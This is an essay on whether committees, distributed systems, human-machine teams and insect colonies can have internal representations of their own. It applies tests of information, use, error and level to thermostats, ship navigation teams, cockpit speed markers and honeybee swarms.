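# Can Groups, Distributed Systems and Human-Machine Combinations Have Internal Representations?

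## What counts as an internal representation, and what counts as an agent

People often talk about groups as if they had a view of the world. They say that a central bank expects inflation to fall, that a swarm of bees has settled on a nest site, or that a company thinks a rival is about to cut its prices. Much of this talk is shorthand for what the members think or do. Philosophers of mind, cognitive scientists and social theorists disagree about whether all of it is, or whether a committee, an insect colony, a network of machines or a person working with a machine can have internal representations in addition to those of its parts.

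An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for some condition, guides the system's behaviour and can be wrong. Researchers ordinarily apply the notion to single animals, people and machines. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes how they use it. To explain how a system performs a task, they suppose that something inside it stands for something else, often outside the system, and try to work out how operations on these stand-ins could produce the performance. For instance, a rat that finds its way through a maze to food may have a state that stands for where the food is.

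A group-level representation is an internal representation that belongs to the group as a whole rather than only to individual members. If each of twelve jurors believes that a witness lied, there are twelve representations of the lie, and it takes a further argument to show that the jury itself has a thirteenth. An agent, in the usual sense, is a system that acts on its representations to reach its goals, so a group with no representations of its own would not be an agent in this sense, however much its members achieved together.

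### Four tests

No definition of representation is generally accepted. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, found "disarray and uncertainty" on the subject. Nearly two decades later Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, did not attempt a single definition, since there might be none that they could all accept. There is more agreement about what a definition has to address. Four working tests, for information, use, possible error and level, cover most of it. They draw on this literature and the literature on group agency. They are checks to run on a case, and some theorists would drop one or add another. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, likewise offers criteria of information, use and misrepresentation as building blocks for a theory rather than as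 necessary and sufficient conditions.

A state passes the test of information if it varies with the condition that it would stand for. For a group, this has to be a state of the whole, and the condition has to lie outside it. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, writes as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If smoke and fire were unrelated, the difference between the two terms would be zero. Because fires make smoke, the difference is positive, and a fire service can use smoke as a stand-in for fire when deciding whether to send a crew.

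This test is very easy to pass. The formula is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, yet few people would say that a fire represents its smoke. Baker and colleagues give the examples of heart rate, which carries information about excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Groups pass the test even more easily because they have so many statistics, such as a crowd's average height, total weight and median opinion, and each of these varies with something.

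Fewer states pass the test of use. A state passes if changing it changes the system's behaviour accordingly. Ramsey makes this point through his job-description challenge, in which anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system around it. Many states that scientists call representations respond reliably to a stimulus and pass an effect along, and Ramsey considers these relays, not representations. Ward (2026) states the general idea more strictly, holding that having the right functional role within a system is both necessary and sufficient for a physical state to be a representation.

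Harding works out a procedure for checking this in language models. A researcher first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads some property of the input off the model's internal activity. For example, the property might be whether a noun is singular or plural, when the model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence about a man with some children. A successful probe shows that the activity carries this information. The researcher then alters the activity so that probes can no longer read the property as confidently, leaves everything else unchanged, and looks at the output. If the model had been using the information, it should now rate the two verb forms about equally. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult, because the same activity may also carry information about the structure of the sentence, which an imprecise change would damage too. The same problem would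 arise with a human group, since taking away a committee's shared report would probably also change whom the members talk to.

The word "accordingly" also matters, because it is possible to use something that carries information without using the information. In Yetman's example, the owner of a street map of Toronto could use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the owner does in finding the way depends on that information. Relevant information can also be in a form that a system can't readily use. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina already carry information about which object a person is looking at, but this information needs much more processing before the rest of the brain can easily use it. Something similar can happen in an organisation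 whose members each hold a piece of the answer in a form that nobody else can combine with the rest.

The most disputed of the four requirements is that error must be possible. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's reason for it: only a system that can get things wrong has something close to meaning when it gets them right. Correlation alone does not allow for error. Many people see faces in electrical sockets. If an area of the brain responds in the same way to sockets and to real faces, then in terms of information it accurately represents "a face or something like one", and has made no error. Baker and colleagues show that the response to a socket counts as an error once we assume that the response serves a task, such as identifying other people. The standard for error therefore comes from what the state is for. Shea (2018), in *Representation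 in Cognitive Science*, derives this standard from "task functions", which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning, has stabilised.

Yetman's account has no error condition. He proposes that a state is a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these four conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. He also objects to tying representation to success, because a map of Toronto is still a map even if someone holds it the wrong way round and keeps getting lost. This seems right, but the test doesn't require success. The navigator is misusing an accurate map, and the test requires only that the map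 could have been inaccurate. If Yetman's conditions are sufficient, a state that meets the test's conditions on information and use but has no clear way of being wrong might still be a representation, so it is safer to call such a case contested than to call it a failure.

None of these accounts is mainly about groups, so the test of level has to come from elsewhere. A state passes if it belongs to the whole and explains something that the members' own states do not. Arguments about group agency use a similar idea. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, grants that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might just be a way of talking about managers, board members or shareholders. He thinks it says more only if social scientists cannot explain what the organisation does without treating it as an agent. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not qualify. Nor do workers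 on strike, because the agents are still the individual workers, even though they act together. The same reasoning applies to representation. If the members' separate beliefs already explain everything the group does, a further belief of the group explains nothing more.

### Ten thermostats and a boiler

A building with ten rooms shows how the tests work and where they get difficult. Each room has its own heater and a thermostat that turns the heater on when the room falls below 19 °C. The average of the ten readings passes the test of information because it carries information about how warm the building is. For example, it drops when a cold front comes through.

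The average temperature fails the test of use. Changing the average always means changing at least one reading, so we have to check whether the heating responds to the average or only to the separate readings. If every room starts at 20 °C with its heater off, warming one room to 22 °C raises the average to 20.2 °C, but every heater stays off. Cooling another room to 18 °C then returns the average to 20 °C, but a heater comes on. The heating therefore responds only to the separate readings, and nothing in the building uses the average. An engineer could calculate the average and learn something from it, but then the engineer would be using it, not the heating system.

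Now suppose a central boiler replaces the ten heaters and warms all the rooms. Its controller averages the ten readings and fires the boiler when the result is below 19 °C. The average carries the same information as before, but the heating now depends on it. The boiler stays off when one room is at 22 °C, another is at 18 °C and the rest are at 20 °C, but it fires when all ten are at 18 °C. It also fires if nine rooms stay at 20 °C and the tenth drops to 9 °C, because the average is then 18.9 °C. Changing the stored average without touching the thermostats would change the heating in just the way one would expect if the number stood for the warmth of the building.

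The average can also be wrong. Suppose one thermostat hangs in a draught and reads 5 °C, although its room, like the other nine, is at 20 °C. The controller calculates an average of 18.5 °C, and the boiler heats a building that is already warm enough. This counts as an error because the boiler is there to keep the rooms warm. Without that purpose, a critic could say that the average correctly registered "a cold building or a draughty thermostat", as with the faces and the sockets. But the purpose comes from the people who installed the boiler, which is a problem for anyone who wants representations that don't depend on intentions. An insect colony may avoid this problem, since natural selection can supply a standard without an installer.

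The remaining test is level. No single thermostat reading explains why the boiler fires, because a room can be at 22 °C with the boiler on or at 18 °C with it off. The average of the ten readings does explain it, so the state passes when compared with the individual thermostats. But the average is stored in the controller, which is also a part of the building. A sceptic can say that the controller has the representation and the building merely contains the controller. The sceptic is clearly right if we replace the controller with a caretaker who reads the ten dials, works out the average and lights the boiler by hand. The caretaker's belief about the building then fully explains why the boiler fires, and the arrangement as a whole has no second belief. The case for assigning the representation to the controller alone is weaker, because the number stored there represents nothing until thermostats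 supply it and a boiler responds to it. Still, whether the state passes the test of level depends on how one divides the system into parts, and many human groups include someone who plays the caretaker's role.

### What an agent is

Most of the debate about groups starts from the definition of agency in *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent has representational states, motivational states, and the capacity to process the two and act on them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. In List's later wording, the representational states encode the agent's "beliefs" about how things are, the motivational states encode its "desires" or "goals" about how it would like things to be, and the agent acts in pursuit of its goals in line with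 its beliefs. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

This definition does not mention brains or even living things, and the example of an agent that motivates List and Pettit's book is a robot. Leaving out brains is deliberate, since requiring them would exclude companies and courts from the start, but it also makes the definition easy to meet. The boiler has a state that tracks the warmth of the building, a target of 19 °C and a way of acting on the difference. List suggests that some artificial systems with limited capacities might be better viewed as advanced tools, and a boiler seems a good candidate, but the three conditions alone do not obviously stop it from counting as an agent. Whether they do depends almost entirely on what counts as a "representational state".

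Shea sets consciousness aside as a separate problem from representation, and notes that a person walking down a busy street processes representations of the path and the passers-by without being conscious of doing so. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that corporations, courts and states can be agents but tentatively argues that they have no conscious experience.

### Realism and instrumentalism

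Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a representational state at all. Realists about representation hold that a representation is an actual inner state with a causal role, and that it could be missing even if behaviour looked the same. Instrumentalists hold that to have a representation is to behave in a certain kind of pattern, one that an observer can predict well by ascribing the representation. (A few theorists would rather explain behaviour without representations altogether.)

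Instrumentalism owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as if it were an agent with beliefs and desires, and explaining and predicting its behaviour on that basis. This works very well for a person or a complex animal, but it does not work for a volcano, whose behaviour is better explained from the physical stance, using physical laws and causes. For Dennett, as List quotes him, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system by definition, so an observer can identify one without examining its internal workings.

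List and Pettit follow Dennett in this, which is partly why their case for group agents is so direct. Economists predict what firms will do by treating them as profit maximisers, and international relations scholars model states as players in a game. List turns this practice into an argument with two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of certain organisations without ascribing agency to them. The second is that if an explanation cannot do without a property, there is provisional reason to think the property is real. He calls the conclusion realism about group agency. The name is likely to mislead, because someone can be a realist about group agents in this sense and still be an instrumentalist about their representations.

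A realist about representation will want more than a pattern in behaviour. *Representation and rationality* argues that agents who learn from their mistakes must be able to misrepresent things, and that this requires inner states that really carry the content and have effects. If that is right, a pattern in behaviour is not enough for an agent that corrects itself. The argument doesn't settle the matter for groups, since a committee might correct itself entirely through its members' representations, without using any state of its own. Frances Egan's position, which Mace and Roskies discuss in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, falls between the two camps. It is realist about the inner states that produce behaviour and pragmatic about what they are said to represent. On this view, the building's stored average would be a real cause of the heating, while "it stands for the warmth of the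 building" would be a useful description that somebody gives of it.

The choice between realism and instrumentalism can settle whether a group has representations before anyone has gathered evidence. In one of the two buildings, ten separate thermostats respond to the same weather, so the ten heaters tend to come on together. In the other, a controller computes an average temperature and fires a boiler. On most days both buildings warm up when it turns cold, and an observer could predict either one by supposing that it "thinks" it is cold and "wants" to be warmer. If having a representation consists in this kind of predictive success, as instrumentalism holds, both buildings have one. If a representation must be an internal state that helps produce the behavior, as realism holds, only the building with the boiler is a candidate. Watching the buildings through years of ordinary weather would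 not settle the disagreement, because it is not about how they behave.

The gap narrows in unusual conditions. If someone opens a window in one room, the first building will heat that room alone, which someone who had credited the whole building with a single view of the temperature would not predict. Dennett requires a system to be "voluminously" predictable, that is, across a wide range of circumstances, so a group that looks unified only on ordinary days may fail his criterion too. Instrumentalists therefore have reason to care about experiments, but they treat the results as further behaviour, while realists treat them as evidence about what is inside the system.

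The four tests lean towards realism, since the test of use requires a state that someone could change, at least in principle, and the test of level requires that state to belong to the whole. A group that passes them meets most of a realist's demands, but an instrumentalist might also accept a group that fails them, and can fairly reply that we predict what foreign governments will do without first looking inside them for beliefs. A realist could also accept a group that an instrumentalist would reject. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, notes that instrumentalist accounts build in some coherence, because they rest on patterns of behaviour, and that realist accounts do not. So a realist could attribute representations to an organisation that keeps an accurate central record and acts on it every day, even if it pursues its aims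 so erratically that treating it as a believer predicts very little.

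## A ship's navigation team

A realist about representation has to look inside a system, which is usually hard. It is easier with a ship's navigation team, whose members do much of their work out loud or on paper. An observer on the bridge can follow information from one person to the next and see what each does with it.

For *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied navigation teams on US Navy ships, beginning in 1984. He set out to examine how individual navigators think, but after his first period at sea he saw how much the thinking depended on the team. He came to treat the whole team as a single "cognitive and computational system", in which computing means carrying a representation from one medium to another. For example, a sighting becomes a spoken number, then a written number, then a pencil line.

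### Fixing the ship's position

For most of a voyage, one person navigates alone. Near a port, the work can become too much for one person, and a team takes over (Seifert and Hutchins, *Learning from Error*). *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition* (Peck and Chemero, 2024) describes the "fix cycle", a routine the team repeats every three minutes. Two people on deck look at landmarks through alidades, which are sights with a compass scale, and read off each landmark's bearing (its direction in degrees clockwise from north). They report the bearings by telephone to a third person, who logs them with the time. A fourth person, the plotter, uses a kind of protractor called a hoey to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. The conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements, relies on the result.

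The plotter draws each line back from a landmark. If a lighthouse bears 315° (north-west) from the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs south-east from the lighthouse. One line doesn't show how far along it the ship is, so the plotter needs a second line that crosses the first.

Suppose the chart has coordinates in miles, with north at the top. Landmark A, at (0, 0), bears 315°, and landmark B, at (4, 0), bears 045°. The line from A is y = −x, the line from B is y = x − 4, and they cross at (2, −2). Landmark C, at (2, 0), is due north of that point, so it should bear 000° and its line should pass through the same point.

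Now suppose an observer reads C as 003°. The line from C then slants slightly west as it runs south, and it misses (2, −2) by 2 × sin 3°, or about 0.1 miles. The three lines now cross at three different points, (2, −2), (1.90, −1.90) and (1.89, −2.11), so the plotter sees a triangle with a longest side of about 0.2 miles instead of almost a single point. The same error shifts the line further when the landmark is more distant. Fernhurst Books' *traditional position fixing* gives the example of a lighthouse six miles away, where a 3° error puts the plot over a quarter of a mile out.

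The team needs the third line to detect mistakes, because two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, however wrong the bearings are. Seifert and Hutchins, who watched the teams at work, report that a fix always has three lines. Peck and Chemero instead describe a fix as having two bearings, with the triangle coming from repeated fixes as the ship moves. Even with three lines, the triangle does not show which bearing is wrong, and some mistakes produce no triangle. For example, if the observers read A as 318° and B as 042°, and get C right, all three lines meet at (2, −2.22), more than 0.2 miles south of the ship.

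Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on these teams, but the teams caught nearly all of the errors themselves. One reason is the triangle, and another is that people in different jobs think about the same number differently. The observer may treat a bearing as just three digits on a scale and easily miss an implausible reading, whereas the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. Sailors also start with the simple jobs and move up, so whoever finds a mistake has usually done the job in which it arose. Some ships add an evaluator, who takes no part in the calculations and checks how well the result fits the world outside.

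### The four tests on the bridge

The fix on the chart easily passes the test of information, because where the lines cross depends on where the ship is. It also clearly passes the test of possible error, because the pencil mark can be a fifth of a mile from the ship's true position, and everyone aboard would call that a mistake. It is a mistake because the job is to keep the ship safe. People set that job, just as people gave the boiler its purpose, but here some of those people are part of the system.

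The evidence on use is less direct, because Hutchins observed the team and did not secretly move the fix to see whether the ship turned. But a misread bearing is a small natural experiment, similar to altering a language model's internal activity while leaving its input alone. When an observer reads 003° instead of 000°, the line on the chart moves although the ship has not, and the plotter responds to the line. Most of the fieldwork evidence concerns effects like this inside the team, because few errors got further. It seems safe to infer from the fix's purpose that the conning officer would steer differently if given a different fix.

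The test of level is harder, because the plotter resembles the caretaker with the boiler. The plotter studies the chart, comes to believe the ship is at (2, −2), and reports that position. A sceptic can say that this belief explains everything that follows. If the system is just the crew, I think the sceptic is probably right, since the chart is then only something the crew look at.

Hutchins draws the boundary more widely, to include the instruments and the chart. That makes the team a hybrid system, whose working parts include both living beings and machines or artefacts. In this larger system, the lines on the chart explain why the plotter comes to doubt a bearing that the observer reported in good faith. Nobody's beliefs explain this, because nobody aboard thought anything was wrong until the third line was on the paper. The caretaker also did the averaging mentally, while the plotter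 finds the position by drawing, and the drawing is still there for the next person if the plotter leaves. So the fix has a good claim to pass the test of level for the crew with its instruments, and a much weaker claim for the crew without them.

Hutchins also argues more generally that a group's organisation gives it abilities that we could not predict from its members. In computer simulations of communities of small neural networks, he found that more communication between the networks did not always help. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) examines how a navigation team coped when an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of equipment as the ship came into harbour, suddenly changing the information available to the team. He thinks it may be quite misleading to attribute the team's new way of working to somebody's conscious plan, as common sense would. Both findings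 are good evidence that organisation matters to what a group can do, but weaker evidence for a group-level representation, because a group can be well organised without having any state that stands for something.

### How a cockpit keeps its landing speeds

The navigation team replaces its fix every few minutes, whereas an airliner's crew creates a record and leaves it alone until it is needed. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes the procedure on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. As the aircraft slows to land, the crew has to extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, so that the wings still produce enough lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

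About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a printed booklet. For a weight of 121,600 pounds, the pilot uses the 122,000-pound card. The pilots then slide small markers called speed bugs around the rims of their two airspeed dials to the speeds on the card, in this case 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The first is the minimum speed with slats and flaps fully in, and the last is the landing speed. Later, when the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying the aircraft calls for the next slat and flap setting, and neither pilot has to recall or read the speed as a number.

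The markers let the pilots do an easier task, seeing whether a needle is close to a marker, instead of recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. Hutchins rejects the usual description of the markers as a memory aid, since they do not improve either pilot's memory. In his view, the cockpit remembers the speeds, because the crew has created a state inside the system, saved it and used it to organise what happens later.

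The markers do well on the first three tests. Their positions correspond to the safe speeds for that weight, the crew uses them to decide when to adjust the wings, and they can be wrong, for instance if someone opens the booklet at the wrong page. The pilots can catch such a mistake because they check their dials against each other and against the card, which also shows the weight.

The test of level gives a less clear result. A pilot flying alone could use the same markers, so much of this memory belongs to one person with an instrument, and the second pilot mainly adds another dial and more checking. The pilots may also remember the speeds themselves, and Hutchins says that we can't know how well or for how long. His account is stylised, based on an airline's manual and his observation of more than 100 flights. It does not separate the effect of the markers from that of the pilots' memories,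 though a simulator experiment with a deliberately misplaced marker might.

### The social parity principle

Describing a crew as a system that computes and remembers does not show that it literally is one. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) argue in *Recognizing group cognition* that groups do have cognitive abilities of their own. Their social parity principle adapts the extended mind argument, according to which a notebook can be part of a person's thinking. Under this principle, if a group tackles a task through a process that we would accept as cognitive had it happened in someone's head, then the group is performing that cognitive process. The principle suits the ship well because in open water a single navigator does the same job, and we readily call that thinking.

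One of Theiner and colleagues' main examples is transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for how couples, families and work teams divide up remembering. Wegner (1995) compares it to a network of computers and identifies three processes: learning who knows what, assigning new items to particular people, and planning how to retrieve an item from the right person. One partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of insurance, and each would know when to ask the other. Theiner and colleagues conclude that such groups have abilities that depend on their organisation and exceed the sum of what the members can do. They add that anyone who rules this out in advance has to explain why cognition should occur at only one level.

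Unlike a navigation team, a couple has no chart. Every piece of information, and every belief about who knows it, is in one partner's head or the other's, so it is much harder to identify a state that belongs to the pair. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, a 2018 review, describes two difficulties that Wegner's theory still faces: choosing the level at which to study these systems, and measuring whether anything emerges in them.

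### Ludwig's objection

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig accepts that groups solve problems their members could not solve alone, but denies that this shows the group itself thinks. When four people lift a piano, nobody concludes that there was a fifth lifter. Similarly, he argues, "they solved the problem" means only that each of them intentionally contributed to the solution. Ludwig says the same about a team that assembles a radio when no member knows all the steps. The members' separate skills and the ways they prompt one another already explain how the radio gets built, so there is no need to posit a memory belonging to the team.

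He also asks what "the same process" means in the social parity principle. If it means only that the group and the individual get the same outputs from the same inputs, the principle is false, because whether a system is thinking depends partly on how it gets from one to the other. If the details of the process also matter, we have to decide whether a process with those details is cognitive, and imagining it inside a head doesn't help. It isn't even clear what it would mean for two observers, a telephone and a plotter to be inside a head. I think this is a strong objection to the principle, but it weakens the case for the ship less, because that case can rest on the details of what the crew and the chart do.

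Peck and Chemero reply that Ludwig's analysis does not fit the fix cycle. Ludwig says that a group solves a problem when every member intentionally contributes to solving it, but a member can read out bearings without knowing what problem the team is working on. If so, the team can succeed without everyone trying to find the ship's position.

The fieldwork makes this reply less convincing. According to Seifert and Hutchins, the observers do know what their numbers are for, but have little reason to think about it while they read the scale. The reply therefore depends on what a crew could do, which may be enough for a philosophical argument but doesn't describe these crews. Ludwig also has an answer for cases where people contribute unknowingly. He says that when walkers crossing a campus unintentionally wear an efficient network of paths into the grass, nobody has solved a problem, but that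 if university planners had arranged for this to happen, the planners would have solved one. He could similarly say that on a ship with an ignorant observer, the plotter and the officers know what the bearings are for, and the observer is helping with their problem.

But Ludwig is arguing against a group-level thinker with its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and a group-level representation requires less than that. He requires "original" intentionality, meaning that a state must be about something without depending on an outside observer to interpret it. Pencil lines on their own don't meet this requirement, since they stand for a position only because of how navigators use them. One could reply that the navigators are part of the system, but Ludwig would presumably say that the intentionality then belongs to the navigators.

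Ludwig allows that a representation can be spread across several people when none of them has the whole solution, as the design of a house can be spread across separate blueprints for each floor. He denies only that it is in a "super-mind", which the definition of an internal representation used here doesn't require. Someone could therefore accept almost all of his argument and still hold that the crew and its chart together have a representation of where the ship is. It would not follow that the group has a belief about the ship's position or wants to reach port.

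### Group cognition without representations

Peck and Chemero object more radically that both sides of this debate take thinking to be the manipulation of representations in a hidden inner realm. Ecological psychologists and enactivists reject this picture and focus instead on how living things interact with their surroundings. Peck and Chemero accordingly rewrite the social parity principle so that the test is whether we would call a process cognitive if "an individual biological organism" carried it out, without mentioning the head. They propose a similar rule for agency. If a group coordinates well enough for us to classify what it does as an action, we should treat it as a real action by a real agent, even if the members' mental representations played no substantial part.

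Peck and Chemero use improvising jazz musicians to illustrate this sort of coordination. The players' bodily movements can become coupled, which coincides with moments when their melodies are coordinated. One drawback of the proposal is that any biological system might then count as an agent to some extent. Peck and Chemero accept this and suggest a continuum from less to more agential. They offer the view as a sketch that deserves more work and do not claim to have defended it.

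Some of this applies to the ship. An observer who reads out three digits without thinking of a direction helps to fix the ship's position without at that moment mentally representing where the ship is. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, Hutchins describes how a later analysis of his video recordings explored the hypothesis that navigation teams are robust partly because of how navigators use their bodies. A full account of the team might well need fewer representations in people's heads than cognitive scientists once assumed.

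However, the argument is about representations inside heads, not a chart on a table. Peck and Chemero describe the plotter as drawing lines from "the representation of the object" on the map. They also say that anyone can watch the crew's computations, such as an observer turning a continuous view into a spoken number, whereas claims about what a brain area represents remain speculation. An anti-representationalist could answer that the chart is a tool whose marks mean something only within the practice of using it. That may be true, but such marks can still pass the test of use.

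If the team lost its chart but coordinated as before, the observers would still take their sights on time and the recorder would still write down the numbers. The team would have three bearings but no position, unless somebody worked one out by other means, which would also require a representation. The argument against group-level representation is more plausible for groups that coordinate without a public record, because anyone who claims that such a group has a representation must first find it.

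## Insect colonies: honeybees choosing a nest and ants carrying a load

In spring, several thousand honeybee workers leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days, while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. Scouts gather at the cavities they find, and the number at each one rises or falls until the swarm flies off to one of them. An observer can count the scouts at each cavity, and if the swarm has a representation of where it ought to live, these numbers are the obvious place to look for it. The swarm keeps no chart or log. It is a decentralised system, meaning that no single part receives all the information or directs the rest, so no bee does the job of the ship's plotter.

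### How a swarm decides

A scout that likes a cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that signals the cavity's direction and distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the cavity themselves and may dance for it too. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) filmed dances for two nest boxes, one of 40 litres, the size bees prefer, and one of 15 litres. In one swarm, dances for the larger box averaged 37.5 waggle runs and dances for the smaller box averaged 14.2. In another swarm, the averages were 34.8 and 13.3. The researchers swapped the sizes of the two boxes halfway through, so a preference for one location cannot explain the difference.

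Better sites therefore gain scouts faster. Each scout gradually loses interest in her site and stops visiting, so a site keeps its support only by attracting recruits. Scouts can speed up the loss of support with the stop signal, a brief vibration that one bee makes while butting a dancer with her head. A dancer usually carries on after one signal but becomes more likely to stop as she receives more.

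*Moving without a purpose*, a study of how swarms find their way, describes how the search ends. Scouts monitor how many others are at the site. Once the number reaches a threshold, or quorum, scouts returning to the cluster start making a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up for flight.

### Who sends stop signals to whom

Foraging bees use stop signals to keep nestmates away from dangerous food sources. In an experiment that *Science* published online in December 2011, the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues studied what these signals do when a swarm is choosing a home. According to the University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision*, they worked on Appledore Island, off the coast of New Hampshire and Maine. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the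 other with yellow.

The team tested two swarms this way, filming the dancers and using a microphone to pick up each signal. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own. At least 46 different bees sent the 213 signals, so a few unusually active scouts do not explain the difference.

Once a swarm had chosen, the pattern disappeared. Dancers then received 185 stop signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts with each colour. In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% in the trials with two boxes, as one would expect if scouts mainly send the signals to dancers for a rival box.

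The signals probably end dances. In recordings of 109 dances from other swarms, the signals were concentrated towards the end, even in long dances. But this evidence comes from their timing, not from an experiment that added or removed signals.

### Why stop signals break a deadlock

Two identical boxes are a problem for a swarm, which has one queen and needs to stay together. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, set out a general version of the model that Seeley's team used to study this problem. For two sites, A and B, it becomes

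dx_A/dt = γ_A x_U − α_A x_A + ρ_A x_A x_U − β_B x_A x_B

dx_B/dt = γ_B x_U − α_B x_B + ρ_B x_B x_U − β_A x_A x_B

x_U = 1 − x_A − x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the proportions of scouts committed to each site, and x_U is the proportion committed to neither. The first term on the right of each rate equation is discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find the site by themselves at rate γ. The second is abandonment, at rate α. The third is recruitment by dancing, at rate ρ, which requires both a committed scout and an uncommitted one. The last is cross-inhibition, in which scouts committed to one site use stop signals, at rate β, to make the other site's scouts uncommitted again.

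If the sites are equally good, each rate is the same for both, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x_A − x_B)/dt = (x_A − x_B)(ρx_U − α)

So a lead for one site grows if ρx_U is larger than α, and shrinks if it is smaller. In other words, the lead grows when each committed scout recruits others at a higher rate than it gives up. The stop-signal rate β does not appear in this condition because stop signals between the two groups remove supporters from each at the same rate. They help the leading site only indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger group recruits more.

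For example, suppose γ and ρ are 2 and α is 0.5. Without stop signals, the model settles with 46% of scouts at each site and 8% uncommitted. Each committed scout then gains recruits at a rate of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, well below α, so any chance lead fades. If β is 6, an even split leaves 34% at each site and 32% uncommitted. The recruitment rate is then 0.64, which is above α, so a small lead grows, and the model settles with about 61% of scouts at one site and 14% at the other.

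The deadlock breaks when β exceeds 4αγρ/(ρ − α)², which is about 3.56 in this example. This threshold depends on how good the sites are. If v is a site's quality, γ and ρ equal v, and α equals 1/v, the threshold becomes 4v³/(1 − v²)². It is 3.56 when v is 2 but only 0.87 when v is 5. A swarm with β at 2 would therefore stay split between two poor sites but would pick one of two good ones at random. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, argue that this would serve a swarm well, because when both sites are poor it is worth waiting for a better one. If none turned up, the scouts could signal more and force a choice before the swarm used up its food.

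This version of the model can't break a tie between three equally good sites, however strong the stop signals are. Reina and colleagues solve the problem by letting recruitment and stop signalling increase together, relative to discovery and abandonment.

### What the number of scouts stands for

The number of scouts at a site carries information about its quality. In one of Seeley and Buhrman's trials, scouts were gathering at a 40-litre box and largely ignoring a 15-litre one. The researchers then widened the larger box's entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, a size bees dislike. Scouts left that box at once, numbers at the smaller box climbed, and within an hour the swarm took off towards it.

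There is also good evidence on use. *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms* (Seeley and Visscher, 2004) compared swarms' behaviour when a site had a single nest box and when it had five identical boxes close together. The five boxes spread the scouts out, so it took longer for any one box to reach a quorum, and piping and take-off came much later. This comes close to meeting the test of use, because the researchers changed the number of scouts at each box without making the site worse, and the swarm's behaviour changed accordingly.

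Whether a swarm can make an error is a more complicated question. Seeley and Buhrman gave each of five swarms one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Four swarms chose the large box, even though some had found smaller ones hours earlier. If swarms chose at random, four or more of the five would pick the best box less than 1% of the time. The remaining swarm chose a 15-litre box because the scouts that visited the large one hardly danced, for unknown reasons.

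This looks like a mistake by a standard that nobody had to set. Natural selection presumably favours swarms that find good homes, which gives the process a task function in Shea's sense. Seeley and Buhrman caution that they ranked the boxes by the bees' own preferences and had not yet measured how well colonies fared in each kind of box.

Whether the large number of scouts at the small box was an error depends on what that number stands for. It can't be the box's quality, because a swarm with two identical boxes ends up with many scouts at one and few at the other, and at least one of those numbers would then be wrong even when the swarm had done everything right. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) describes a related feature of the model, in which small changes in the options' relative value don't reverse a group's choice once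 it has settled on one option. A quorum seems to stand for something like "no site we know of is better than this one", which would be correct for either of two identical boxes and wrong for the swarm that moved to the small one. "This site is good enough" would also fit most of the evidence, and on that reading the fifth swarm made no mistake. Error is therefore possible on one plausible reading, but the experiments don't establish that this reading is right.

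The swarm does better than the ship's crew on the test of level. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees in a swarm never visit a potential site and most scouts visit only one, yet the swarm compares the sites. A scout that detects a quorum learns that many bees are at her site but not that it beat four others. Her own state therefore doesn't contain the comparison, whereas the caretaker with the ten dials knew the average.

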